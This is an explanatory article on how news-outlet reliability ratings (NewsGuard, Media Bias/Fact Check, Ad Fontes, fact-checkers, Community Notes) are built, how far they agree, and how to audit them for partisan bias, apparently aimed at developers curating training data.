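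NewsGuard rates a site with 100 points as having "high credibility". Sites with 75 to 99 points are "generally credible", and those with 60 to 74 are "credible with exceptions". NewsGuard calls anything below 60 unreliable and tells readers to proceed with caution, or with maximum caution below 40. An analyst who thinks a site may fail a criterion asks its owner for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the rating.

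An outlet that fails only NewsGuard's criterion on publishing false content scores 78, which makes it "generally credible". It would probably score lower, because NewsGuard lists that failure as a reason to fail the 18-point criterion as well. An outlet that fails both scores 60, the lowest score that still counts as credible. If it also leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected, its score drops to 47.5.

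An outlet can also score badly without publishing anything false. One that hides its owner, editors and writers and doesn't label its advertising loses 25 of 100 points. If it also publishes no corrections and mixes opinion with news, its score falls to 50. The result on each criterion is therefore more useful than the total to a developer who wants to know how often an outlet is right.

Researchers often split outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy at a NewsGuard score of 60. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, an audit covering 2019 to 2024, warns that this can distort results because a few outlets that publish a great deal, such as Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score close to 60. A change on one criterion can move such an outlet, and everything it publishes, from one group to the other.

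### Separate scales for bias and facts

Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating site that researchers compared with Wikipedia's list, scores politics and accuracy separately. According to its *Methodology*, the bias scale runs from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). An outlet's economic and social positions count for 35% each, and the balance of its news reports and the slant of its editorials count for 15% each.

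The factual scale runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact checks count for 40% of the score, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness for 10%. In the site's example, an outlet gets 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these four measures. Its weighted total is 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which is rated "Mixed". Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor has the final say.

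Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes an overall credibility rating, which again mixes the two scales. An outlet earns up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for being near the political centre, up to two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. Suppose two new outlets with few readers are both rated "High" for facts, which is worth three points. If one is rated "Least Biased", it gets three more and reaches six, which is high credibility. If the other is rated "Left" or "Right", it gets only one more and reaches four, which is medium credibility. The difference has nothing to do with accuracy, although the rule treats left and right alike. A developer should use the factual scale, or preferably its separate parts.

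Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a well-known chart of news outlets, starts by rating individual articles and broadcasts. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least three analysts rate each item, including one who leans left, one from the centre and one who leans right. They usually meet on a video call, read the article and score it separately. If all three scores are within eight points of each other for both reliability and bias, the company averages them. If not, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still can't agree, a second panel takes over.

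The mixed panel is a sensible way to limit the influence of one analyst's politics. It is less effective against assumptions that all three analysts share, since applicants must live in the United States and everyone learns the same method. Discussion also makes the final scores less independent, because a persuasive analyst can change the other two analysts' minds.

Bias scores run from −42 to +42 and reliability scores from 0 to 64. The reliability score depends on the kind of article as well as its truth, so an accurate opinion column scores lower than an accurate news report. Factual reporting gets 48 to 64, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32. Scores below 24 indicate a reliability problem, and those below 16 are for misleading or false content.

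Otero and colleagues combine article scores into an outlet score using a secret formula that gives extra weight to the worst articles. They argue that an outlet with even 5% inaccurate or fabricated content is highly unreliable. That may be a reasonable standard for a newspaper, but a source that is right 95% of the time would raise the probability of the earlier claim from 0.30 to 0.89. Analysts also pick prominent articles rather than a random sample, and 15 are enough to rate a website. A developer could do better by using the scores for individual articles instead of the outlet score. The company also has a model that rates about 150,000 articles a day, and its scores differ from those of the human analysts by about four points on average.

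### Certifying the newsroom

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, certifies how a newsroom works and does not judge its articles. According to the initiative's *FAQ*, an outlet begins by assessing itself against 130 criteria and can publish its answers in a transparency report. If it wants a certificate, an independent auditor checks whether it meets the standard. The certificate lasts two years, with a further audit in between. The standard requires, among other things, internal rules for ensuring accuracy, a system for correcting errors and clear labels on automatically generated news.

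According to the Journalism Trust Initiative, more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries were using its standard by mid-2026, and over 900 had published transparency reports. Developers should not treat these reports as certificates, because an outlet can publish one whatever its answers are. Outlets also choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, so the auditors have some reason to be lenient.

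Good procedures probably make errors less common, but a certificate doesn't show by how much. The lack of a certificate isn't evidence against an outlet either, because the outlet may never have applied or may not have had the money for an audit.

### Why false verdicts do not give an error rate

Fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes investigate particular claims and publish a verdict on each. They look for claims that seem suspicious and that many people have seen, rather than choosing at random, so the number of an outlet's claims they have found false doesn't measure its error rate.

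For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected more than 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and 2022. Only 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", compared with 28.65% of Snopes's. These percentages cover only the claims each organisation chose to check, so neither figure measures how accurate public statements are in general.

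Suppose fact-checkers examine a large newspaper and a small website, and choose mostly claims that look wrong:

| | Large newspaper | Small website |
|---|---|---|
| Claims published | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 200 | 100 |
| Actual error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Claims checked | 50 | 5 |
| Checked claims found false | 40 | 4 |
| Share of checked claims found false | 80% | 80% |

The website is wrong five times as often as the newspaper, but the fact-checkers' verdicts don't show this. The newspaper has ten times as many false verdicts, and the share of checked claims that were false is the same for both. Someone would have to check a random sample of claims from each outlet to find the difference. With 200 claims from each, they would expect about four false ones (2%) from the newspaper and 20 (10%) from the website, with standard errors of about one and two percentage points.

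This mistake can affect outlet ratings too. Media Bias/Fact Check gives one penalty point for each failed fact check in the past five years, up to ten. If neither outlet corrected its errors and both scored perfectly on everything else, the newspaper's factual score would be 10 × 0.40 = 4.0, or "Mostly Factual", and the website's would be 4 × 0.40 = 1.6, or "High". Media Bias/Fact Check reduces the problem by ignoring corrected errors and searching for misinformation itself, but its scale does not adjust for how much an outlet publishes.

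The number of failed checks also depends on how many fact-checkers are working. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted ten new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. If fact-checkers publish less, outlets will fail fewer checks without becoming more accurate.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Verdicts on individual claims are still useful, provided that different fact-checkers reach the same ones. Lee and colleagues used software to find 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to see why the ratings differed:

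- In 98 cases, Snopes had used a finer set of ratings, with labels such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire".
- In 59, the two had concentrated on different parts of the claim.
- In 57, the claims were similar but differed in a key detail.
- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false, a difference the researchers put down to timing.
- In one, the two contradicted each other, over what Ben Carson had said about stripping people of citizenship for voter fraud.

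The impressive figure of one contradiction in 749 pairs comes from a generous way of counting. If we drop only the 57 pairs that didn't address the same claim, the ratings match in 521 of 692, or 75%. A difference in focus can matter a lot to a developer who needs a single label. Snopes rated a claim about a 21% pay rise for members of Congress false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

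Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one in ten statements. They agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the "half true" or "mostly false" range. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Fact checking*, they gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements they both checked and close ratings to another 22.

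Whether that is good depends on how much agreement chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two raters gave the same verdict 64% of the time, and chance alone would produce 24%, their kappa would be 0.40 / 0.76, or about 0.53. In an early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called it much too low for social science. But basic kappa counts "false" against "mostly false" as the same disagreement as "false" against "true", so it can make small disagreements look worse than they are.

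*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The *Post* had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact had. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive the statements were, but never disagreed about the basic verdict. Their agreement on verdicts is less surprising than it sounds, because the study was about statements already known to be false or misleading.

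These comparisons all use claims that both organisations had chosen to check. A stricter test gives several fact-checkers the same material. The Patriot Post's *Studies show professional fact checking is subjective* (2024), a hostile account on a conservative site, cites a study in which three fact-checkers all agreed on only 49.3% of 207 articles, with a kappa of 0.38. In another study, kappa was 0.42. Whole articles are harder to rate than single claims, and three people are less likely to agree than two. Even so, these results suggest that the near-perfect agreement in Lee's study depends partly on which claims fact-checkers choose to check.

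Developers can probably safely use the clear verdicts at either end of the scale as evidence. A "half true" rating is better treated as a sign that the claim is ambiguous than as a measure of how true it is.

### Combining the raters

Combining ratings may help if each rater has its own quirks. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) collected six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains.

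| Set of ratings | Domains rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| Lasser and colleagues, compiled from several published lists | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 |
| Iffy index of unreliable sources | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
| Eight professional fact-checkers, rating how much they trusted each site | 60 |

The correlation between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. A correlation of 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most raters therefore put outlets in a similar order, though some pairs agreed only weakly.

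The researchers then built a single score in several steps:

1. They rescaled every set of ratings to run from 0 to 1. Some raters had scored more than one quality, so the six sources produced 16 columns of ratings.
2. Most domains were missing most ratings. A statistical model filled each gap with a prediction based on the ratings that were available, a process called imputation.
3. They ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one domain to another. When raters largely agree, this sum works much like an average of their opinions.
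4. They rescaled the sum, called the first principal component or PC1, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The first principal component captured 68% of the variation in the ratings. Reuters scored 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and the alternative-health site Natural News 0.00. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings for licensing reasons, but Lin and colleagues got very similar results when they included them.

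Only 60 domains had ratings from the eight fact-checkers, so the model filled in more than 99% of that column. The researchers tried several versions of the imputation and kept the one in which the raters agreed most. That choice builds in some agreement, although simulations suggested that the method recovered missing ratings fairly well. The 68% also overstates the agreement, because 13 of the 16 columns came from three sources, and some of those columns were averages or minimums of others.

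PC1 includes ratings of how politically unbiased an outlet is as well as how accurate it is, so an accurate but strongly partisan outlet will tend to lose points. A score of 0.86 also doesn't mean that 86% of the outlet's claims are true. To estimate that percentage, a developer would have to check a sample of claims, as with Wikipedia's categories.

### What agreement can and cannot show

The agreement Lin and colleagues found is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. If each rater were just expressing its own taste, six sets of ratings with different scoring systems would be unlikely to put outlets in similar orders. Combining the ratings also reduces errors peculiar to one rater. If six raters each made independent errors of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error in their average would be about 0.04.

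But averaging does not remove an error that all the raters make. If all six scored every tabloid 0.20 too low because they disliked tabloids, the average would be 0.20 too low, and the raters would still agree with each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias present in every set of ratings would carry over into their scores. Such a bias is quite possible, because raters tend to value the same professional habits, like publishing corrections and naming sources, and some rely on the same fact-checkers.

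Some of the six sets of ratings aren't independent of each other. The Iffy index, for example, is a list of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility. To turn the list into ratings, the researchers gave 0 to every site on it and 1 to every other site. The conspiracy site What Does It Mean wasn't on the list, so it got a 1 from Iffy and a 0 from the fact-checkers.

A high correlation can also hide large disagreements about particular outlets. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check but only 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Raters can easily separate Reuters from Natural News, and a few dozen easy cases like that will raise a correlation.

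### The complaint that raters are harsher on conservatives

Conservatives make much the same complaint about professional raters as about Wikipedia. InfluenceWatch reports that several critics on the right accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and being biased against conservative outlets. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets.

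NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), part of its legal dispute with Ferguson's agency, replies that NewsGuard scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. NewsGuard also points out that the left-leaning site Consortium News sued it over a low rating and lost.

These examples show that NewsGuard doesn't automatically prefer the left-leaning outlet. But the company chose the pairs itself, and three pairs are too few to show how it treats either side on average. Other raters may also rank the same outlets differently. On PC1, the *Daily Caller* again scores higher than *Daily Kos* (0.47 to 0.41), but MSNBC scores higher than Fox (0.59 to 0.53).

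NewsGuard's more general defence is that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish a correction. That rule is neutral, but it can still affect one side more. If conservative outlets tend to be newer, for example, they may be less likely to have a formal corrections page, however accurate their stories are. Raters also have to judge what counts as "egregiously misleading".

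In July 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check's published totals included 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones with low credibility ratings. Its *About This Data* attributes the gap partly to users submitting more right-wing sites for review. It also cites hidden ownership, false claims about vaccines, climate and elections, and networks of more than 1,000 right-leaning sites that imitate local newspapers.

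The larger number of sources on the right can explain only part of the gap. The site lists 4,172 sources as right or right-centre and 3,206 as left or left-centre. About 30% of those on the right have low credibility, compared with about 16% of those on the left. These shares are rough because the low-credibility counts also include some sources with only a slight lean, and neither count includes another 1,402 low-credibility sources. The networks could account for much of the rest, because counting hundreds of nearly identical sites run by one company separately makes one publisher's bad practices look like a feature of a whole political side.

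Under the remaining explanations, right-leaning sites are less accurate or less open. That may be true, but the rater's own scores can't prove it, because the critics dispute those scores.

### Outlets that raters miss or misjudge

NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of engagement with online news and information. That is good coverage of what people read, but not of a pretraining collection, which includes many sites that hardly anyone visits.

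Coverage is also thinner outside the United States. Ad Fontes began regularly rating foreign outlets' domestic coverage only in March 2025 and had rated just over 140 by July 2026, out of about 4,770 fully rated sources. Its analysts may use translation tools for articles in other languages, and translation could hide loaded wording. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method remains tailored to American politics. According to Ryan, fact-checkers work in about 70 languages, so thousands of languages have no fact-checkers.

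Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a newer composite, combines more lists to widen coverage. One added list contains 365 European outlets used by the French weekly *Courrier International*. The magazine describes its sources in words, so an analyst had to turn each description into a number. Adding this list helps fill a gap, but it favours outlets whose articles a French editor has found worth translating.

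Some rules work badly for small outlets or those in dangerous places. NewsGuard normally expects at least one published correction a year, so a careful village newspaper that had nothing to correct could lose 12.5 points. Outlets that withhold reporters' names to protect the reporters lose five points, which NewsGuard admits is a weakness. Media Bias/Fact Check takes credibility points off outlets in countries where the press is not free. In its example, the *Bangkok Post* earns six points, enough for high credibility. It then loses one because of where it is based, which lowers its rating to medium.

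Small outlets can also be rated too highly. A website that no fact-checker has examined has no failed fact checks, so it gets a perfect mark on the largest part of Media Bias/Fact Check's factual score unless a reviewer finds misinformation there. A developer should therefore record how much evidence supports each rating and keep "unrated" as a separate label. Giving unrated outlets a middling score would treat a careful local paper and a new hoax site as if someone had examined both and found them average.

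## How to test reliability ratings for partisan bias

Most complaints about reliability ratings are based on raters marking down more right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones. That difference could come from bias in the raters or from a real difference in how often the outlets publish false claims. Equal ratings wouldn't show that a rater is unbiased either, since the rater could have been lenient with the less accurate side. A test for partisan bias therefore needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the rater.

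### An even-handed rater with uneven results

Suppose that 10 of 100 left-leaning outlets and 30 of 100 right-leaning outlets are unreliable (these numbers are invented). On each side, a rater who ignores politics correctly flags 80% of the unreliable outlets and wrongly flags 10% of the reliable ones.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outlets | 10 | 30 |
| Reliable outlets | 90 | 70 |
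| Unreliable outlets flagged (80%) | 8 | 24 |
| Reliable outlets flagged by mistake (10%) | 9 | 7 |
| Total flags | 17 | 31 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 77% |

A conservative could complain that the rater flags nearly twice as many outlets on the right, and a progressive that most of the flags on the left are mistakes, compared with fewer than a quarter of those on the right. Both complaints are accurate, even though the rater treats the two sides identically. If 30 left-leaning outlets and 10 right-leaning ones were unreliable instead, every number in the table would switch columns, and each critic could make the other's complaint.

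Suppose the rater responds to the criticism by flagging 20 outlets on each side. On the left, that might mean catching 8 of the 10 unreliable outlets and wrongly flagging 12 of the 90 reliable ones. On the right, it might mean catching only 16 of the 30 unreliable outlets and wrongly flagging 4 of the 70 reliable ones. The totals now match, but the rater has become biased, because a reliable left-leaning outlet is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a reliable right-leaning one.

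### Why flags cannot be fair in every way

Researchers worked out the general problem during an argument about COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally trustworthy for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equally trustworthy labels led to unequal errors because the two groups reoffended at different rates (51% of the black defendants in the data and 39% of the white ones).

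Her equation applies just as well to news outlets. Let *p* be the share of outlets on one side that are unreliable, *v* the share of flags that are correct, *m* the share of unreliable outlets that the rater misses, and *w* the share of reliable outlets that the rater wrongly flags. Then:

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both sides but *p* differs, *w* has to differ too. Suppose 77% of the rater's flags on the left in the table had to be correct, as on the right, while it still caught 80% of the unreliable outlets. The equation gives a *w* of 2.6% for the left, or about two wrongly flagged outlets instead of nine. A reliable right-leaning outlet, still facing a 10% risk, would then be almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a reliable left-leaning one. If the rater still made nine mistakes on the left, 77% accuracy would require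 about 31 correct flags, but only 10 left-leaning outlets are unreliable.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Applied to outlets, it involves three conditions. An outlet with a score of 0.8 should have an 80% chance of being reliable, whichever side it is on. The average score of reliable outlets should be the same on both sides, and so should the average score of unreliable outlets. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the two sides have equal shares of reliable outlets. A method can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof covers human raters as well as algorithms, so replacing a panel of editors with software would not avoid the trade-off.

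Equal error rates seem the better standard for a test of bias, because they show whether outlets with the same record get the same treatment. But the share of flags that are correct matters to anyone who uses them, since a flag that is correct 47% of the time is much weaker evidence than one that is correct 77% of the time. An auditor should publish both measures. The conflict between them shrinks as raters improve. If the rater caught 99% of unreliable outlets and wrongly flagged 1% of reliable ones, 92% of the flags on the left and 98% of those on the right would be correct.

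### An audit that holds accuracy fixed

To find out whether a real set of ratings is biased, an auditor needs to compare outlets that are equally accurate. One way to do it is this:

1. Choose outlets from both sides, and take their leaning from something other than the ratings under test, such as the politics of their audiences.
2. Draw a random sample of factual claims from everything each outlet published in a set period. Claims that fact-checkers picked out as suspicious won't do.
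3. Rewrite each claim as a plain sentence, without the outlet's name, the writer's name or any telltale wording.
4. Give each claim to equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning checkers. They look for evidence separately and record their verdicts before talking to each other.
5. Work out what share of each outlet's claims is true. Average the verdicts within each political group, then average the two groups.
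6. Fit the equation *rating* = *a* + *b* × *accuracy* + *c* × *leaning*, where leaning is 0 for left and 1 for right.

*c* is the estimated bias. If ratings run from 0 to 100 and *c* is −6, right-leaning outlets are rated six points lower than equally accurate left-leaning ones. The auditor should also check whether *b* is the same on both sides, since a rater could treat accurate outlets fairly on both sides and still rate inaccurate ones too generously on one side.

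An audit that covers more outlets can detect a smaller bias. Suppose the ratings of equally accurate outlets typically differ by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to politics. With *n* outlets on each side, the standard error of *c* is about 15 × √(2/*n*), and the audit has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a bias 2.8 times the standard error.

| Outlets on each side | Standard error | Bias the audit would probably detect |
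|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 1.1 points | 3 points |

If leaning and accuracy are strongly related, the audit needs somewhat more outlets, because it has fewer equally accurate pairs to compare.

Checking too few claims per outlet can make an unbiased rater look biased. Suppose left-leaning outlets average 95% accuracy and right-leaning ones 90%, with a typical spread of 5 points within each side. If an unbiased rater gives two rating points for every point of accuracy, the right scores 10 points lower because its outlets are less accurate. But the auditor has only a noisy estimate of each outlet's accuracy, which weakens the measured link between accuracy and ratings. The audit's equation then counts part of the rating gap as an effect of political leaning. With 25 claims per outlet, the audit would report a false bias of about 5 points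 against the right. With 100 claims the false bias falls to about 2 points, and with 400 to less than 1. Statisticians can estimate the sampling error and correct for it. Without that correction, an audit will tend to find bias against whichever side is less accurate.

All this takes a lot of work. With 100 outlets on each side and 100 claims from each outlet, there are 20,000 claims to check. If six checkers each spend 15 minutes on every claim, that comes to 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

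Contested facts are hard to check, even in a well-funded audit. If the checkers split along party lines, they may be disagreeing about a definition, as was partly the case in Wikipedia's dispute over the Anti-Defamation League. The auditor can report how many claims split the checkers by party and calculate *c* with and without those claims. If *c* changes much, the audit hasn't settled whether the ratings are biased.

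Omission is harder to deal with, because an outlet can get a perfect score while reporting only the stories that suit its side. An auditor could list important events and check which outlets covered them, but somebody has to decide which events are important.

The choice of topics can also bias the result. An outlet that publishes mostly football scores will look more accurate than one that covers vaccines, so the auditor should compare outlets within each subject. Letting the researchers pick the claims doesn't solve the problem, and *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) criticizes survey studies for letting researchers choose the headlines. Hiding the source from the checkers may not work well, since a claim about a scandal that only one side covers reveals its source. Asking the checkers to guess each claim's source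 would show how often this happens.

Finally, a bias in this sense need not come from political hostility. NewsGuard takes points off for missing corrections and undisclosed owners, so a gap in scores could reflect those practices instead. Repeating the audit with only NewsGuard's criterion on false content would help separate the two explanations.

### What politically balanced crowds find

An easier approach keeps the outlets' names visible but asks members of the public instead of experts, counting both parties equally. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two such surveys. In each, about 1,000 Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sites. Lin and colleagues classify the sites as 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 fake news sites. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale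 from 1 to 5. The last column averages the two parties' ratings.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox more than Daily Kos. Both parties put the fake sites near the bottom, and professional fact-checkers broadly agreed, so it is hard to dismiss the low ratings of the worst sites as liberal prejudice.

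The method is much weaker at comparing highly rated sources. Fox's balanced rating is above the mainstream average because Republicans like it so much, which doesn't measure how often its reports are true. People also rated sources by name, and they mostly distrust sites they have never heard of. That is usually sensible, but it penalises obscure specialist journals as well as obscure hoax sites. In 2018 Facebook planned to ask only readers who knew a source, but Rand objected that most people who know fake news sites like them. He and Pennycook suggested showing people sample articles before they rate a source.

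The partisan balance of a rating also depends on how individual ratings are averaged. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used ratings from 970 Americans, averaged them within each party and then averaged the two results. A simple average of all 970 would have given more weight to whichever party had more people in the sample.

Rand and other researchers later used balanced ratings to study whether Twitter punished conservatives unfairly. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarizes the study, which Mosleh and colleagues published in *Nature*. The researchers sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group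 had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality outlets, whether the outlets were rated by fact-checkers or by a politically balanced group from the public. The researchers found a similar association in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

This is a real example of the pattern in the hypothetical table. A neutral rule against misinformation would have produced more suspensions on one side, so the gap in suspensions is evidence of neither bias nor fairness. MIT Sloan notes that the analysis does not rule out some bias by the platforms. The users were unusually political and don't represent conservatives or liberals in general. Rand added that his argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

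The study also measured what people shared rather than what outlets published. A few very unreliable sites with enthusiastic readers could account for most of the low-quality links even if typical outlets on the two sides were equally accurate. The same caution applies to *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, which compared seven social media platforms and found lower-quality news on the more right-leaning ones, with a correlation of −0.93. Its result is a reason to expect unequal shares of unreliable outlets, but it relies on ratings of the outlets, so it can't show that such ratings are fair.

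### How Community Notes scores a note

Judging posts one at a time avoids relying on an outlet's reputation. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) write a note under a post they think is misleading. Other users rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

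Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, describe the original scoring model. It codes the ratings as 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, with 0.5 for the later "somewhat helpful" option, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

*predicted rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is how generous ratings are overall.
- *i*ᵤ is how much more generous this user is than others.
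- *i*ₙ is how helpful people find this note, after allowing for their viewpoints.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, as positions on a line with 0 in the middle. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The model receives no information about anyone's politics. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to reduce the sum of its squared prediction errors and a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is smaller, the model uses them to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it raises a note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ. In the original version, a note appeared publicly if *i*ₙ reached 0.40. The system marked a note unhelpful if *i*ₙ was −0.08 or below, and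 notes in between needed more ratings.

A small example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose two notes each have ratings from 90 users at −1 on the line and 10 at +1, and each note gets 90 helpful ratings and 10 unhelpful ones. For simplicity, let *μ* be 0.3, give every user an *i*ᵤ of 0 and ignore the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from users at −1 | 81 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
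| Helpful ratings from users at +1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note's helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Result | Published | Needs more ratings |

For Note B, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for users at −1 and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for users at +1, which matches how they voted. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would have published both notes.

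After a first round of scoring, the system removed users whose early ratings had matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time, as well as users who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. The system then ran the model again. X has since added more models and checks.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In April 2022, people who saw notes the algorithm had chosen were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the chosen notes scored higher on perceived helpfulness than notes from simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The surveys did not check whether the notes were true.

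### Which party gets more notes

Renault and colleagues used Community Notes to avoid the charge that liberal fact-checkers had judged the posts. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that users had proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. Of those, 10.41% reached helpful status, compared with 6.78% of the notes on posts by Democrats. Posts by Republicans therefore received 1.5 times as many proposed notes, and each note was 1.5 times as likely to reach helpful status, so they received 2.3 times as many helpful notes (13,658 to 5,911). The ratio was as low as 1.7 when the researchers inferred party in other ways. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes.

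Renault and colleagues considered two other explanations for the imbalance. One is that Republicans post more, but Democrats outnumbered Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts. The other is that Democrats write more of the notes. The researchers argue that if this were the cause, requiring agreement across the partisan divide should shrink the imbalance, but it grew.

This is better evidence than a count of low ratings, because raters on both sides had to agree. But even if both parties were equally accurate, notes on Republican posts could succeed more often if Republican raters were more willing than Democratic raters to accept corrections of their own side. The posts were also not a random sample. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites research in which note writers more often targeted Republicans, while ordinary users who requested notes more often targeted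 Democrats.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found a similar gap among American posts that were still online. Of the posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a helpful note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. They warn that part of this gap could arise if left-leaning users more often delete a post once a helpful note appears. Together, the studies make it likely that Republicans on X shared more misleading posts in this period, but how many more is uncertain. The studies don't show whether NewsGuard or Wikipedia treats a given conservative outlet fairly.

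### Agreement between parties is not truth

A true note can fail because one side refuses to accept it, and a false note can succeed if both sides believe it. Failed notes are easier to count than false ones that succeed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only about 12% of notes calling a post misleading were published. In the United States, 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were published, compared with 6.0% of those about presidential candidates and parties. The figure for notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict was 5.5%. Some of the failed notes must have been bad, since people write many partisan notes about candidates. But *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation went unpublished.

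Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) found the same weakness in notes about four recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany in the later version of their study, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. In the system's defence, it was built to avoid publishing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones, and the notes it does publish tend to agree with professional fact-checkers. That is a reasonable choice for a platform that wants both parties to trust its notes, but published notes are a poor way to count an outlet's errors because they miss most of the errors on the subjects where people accuse raters of bias.

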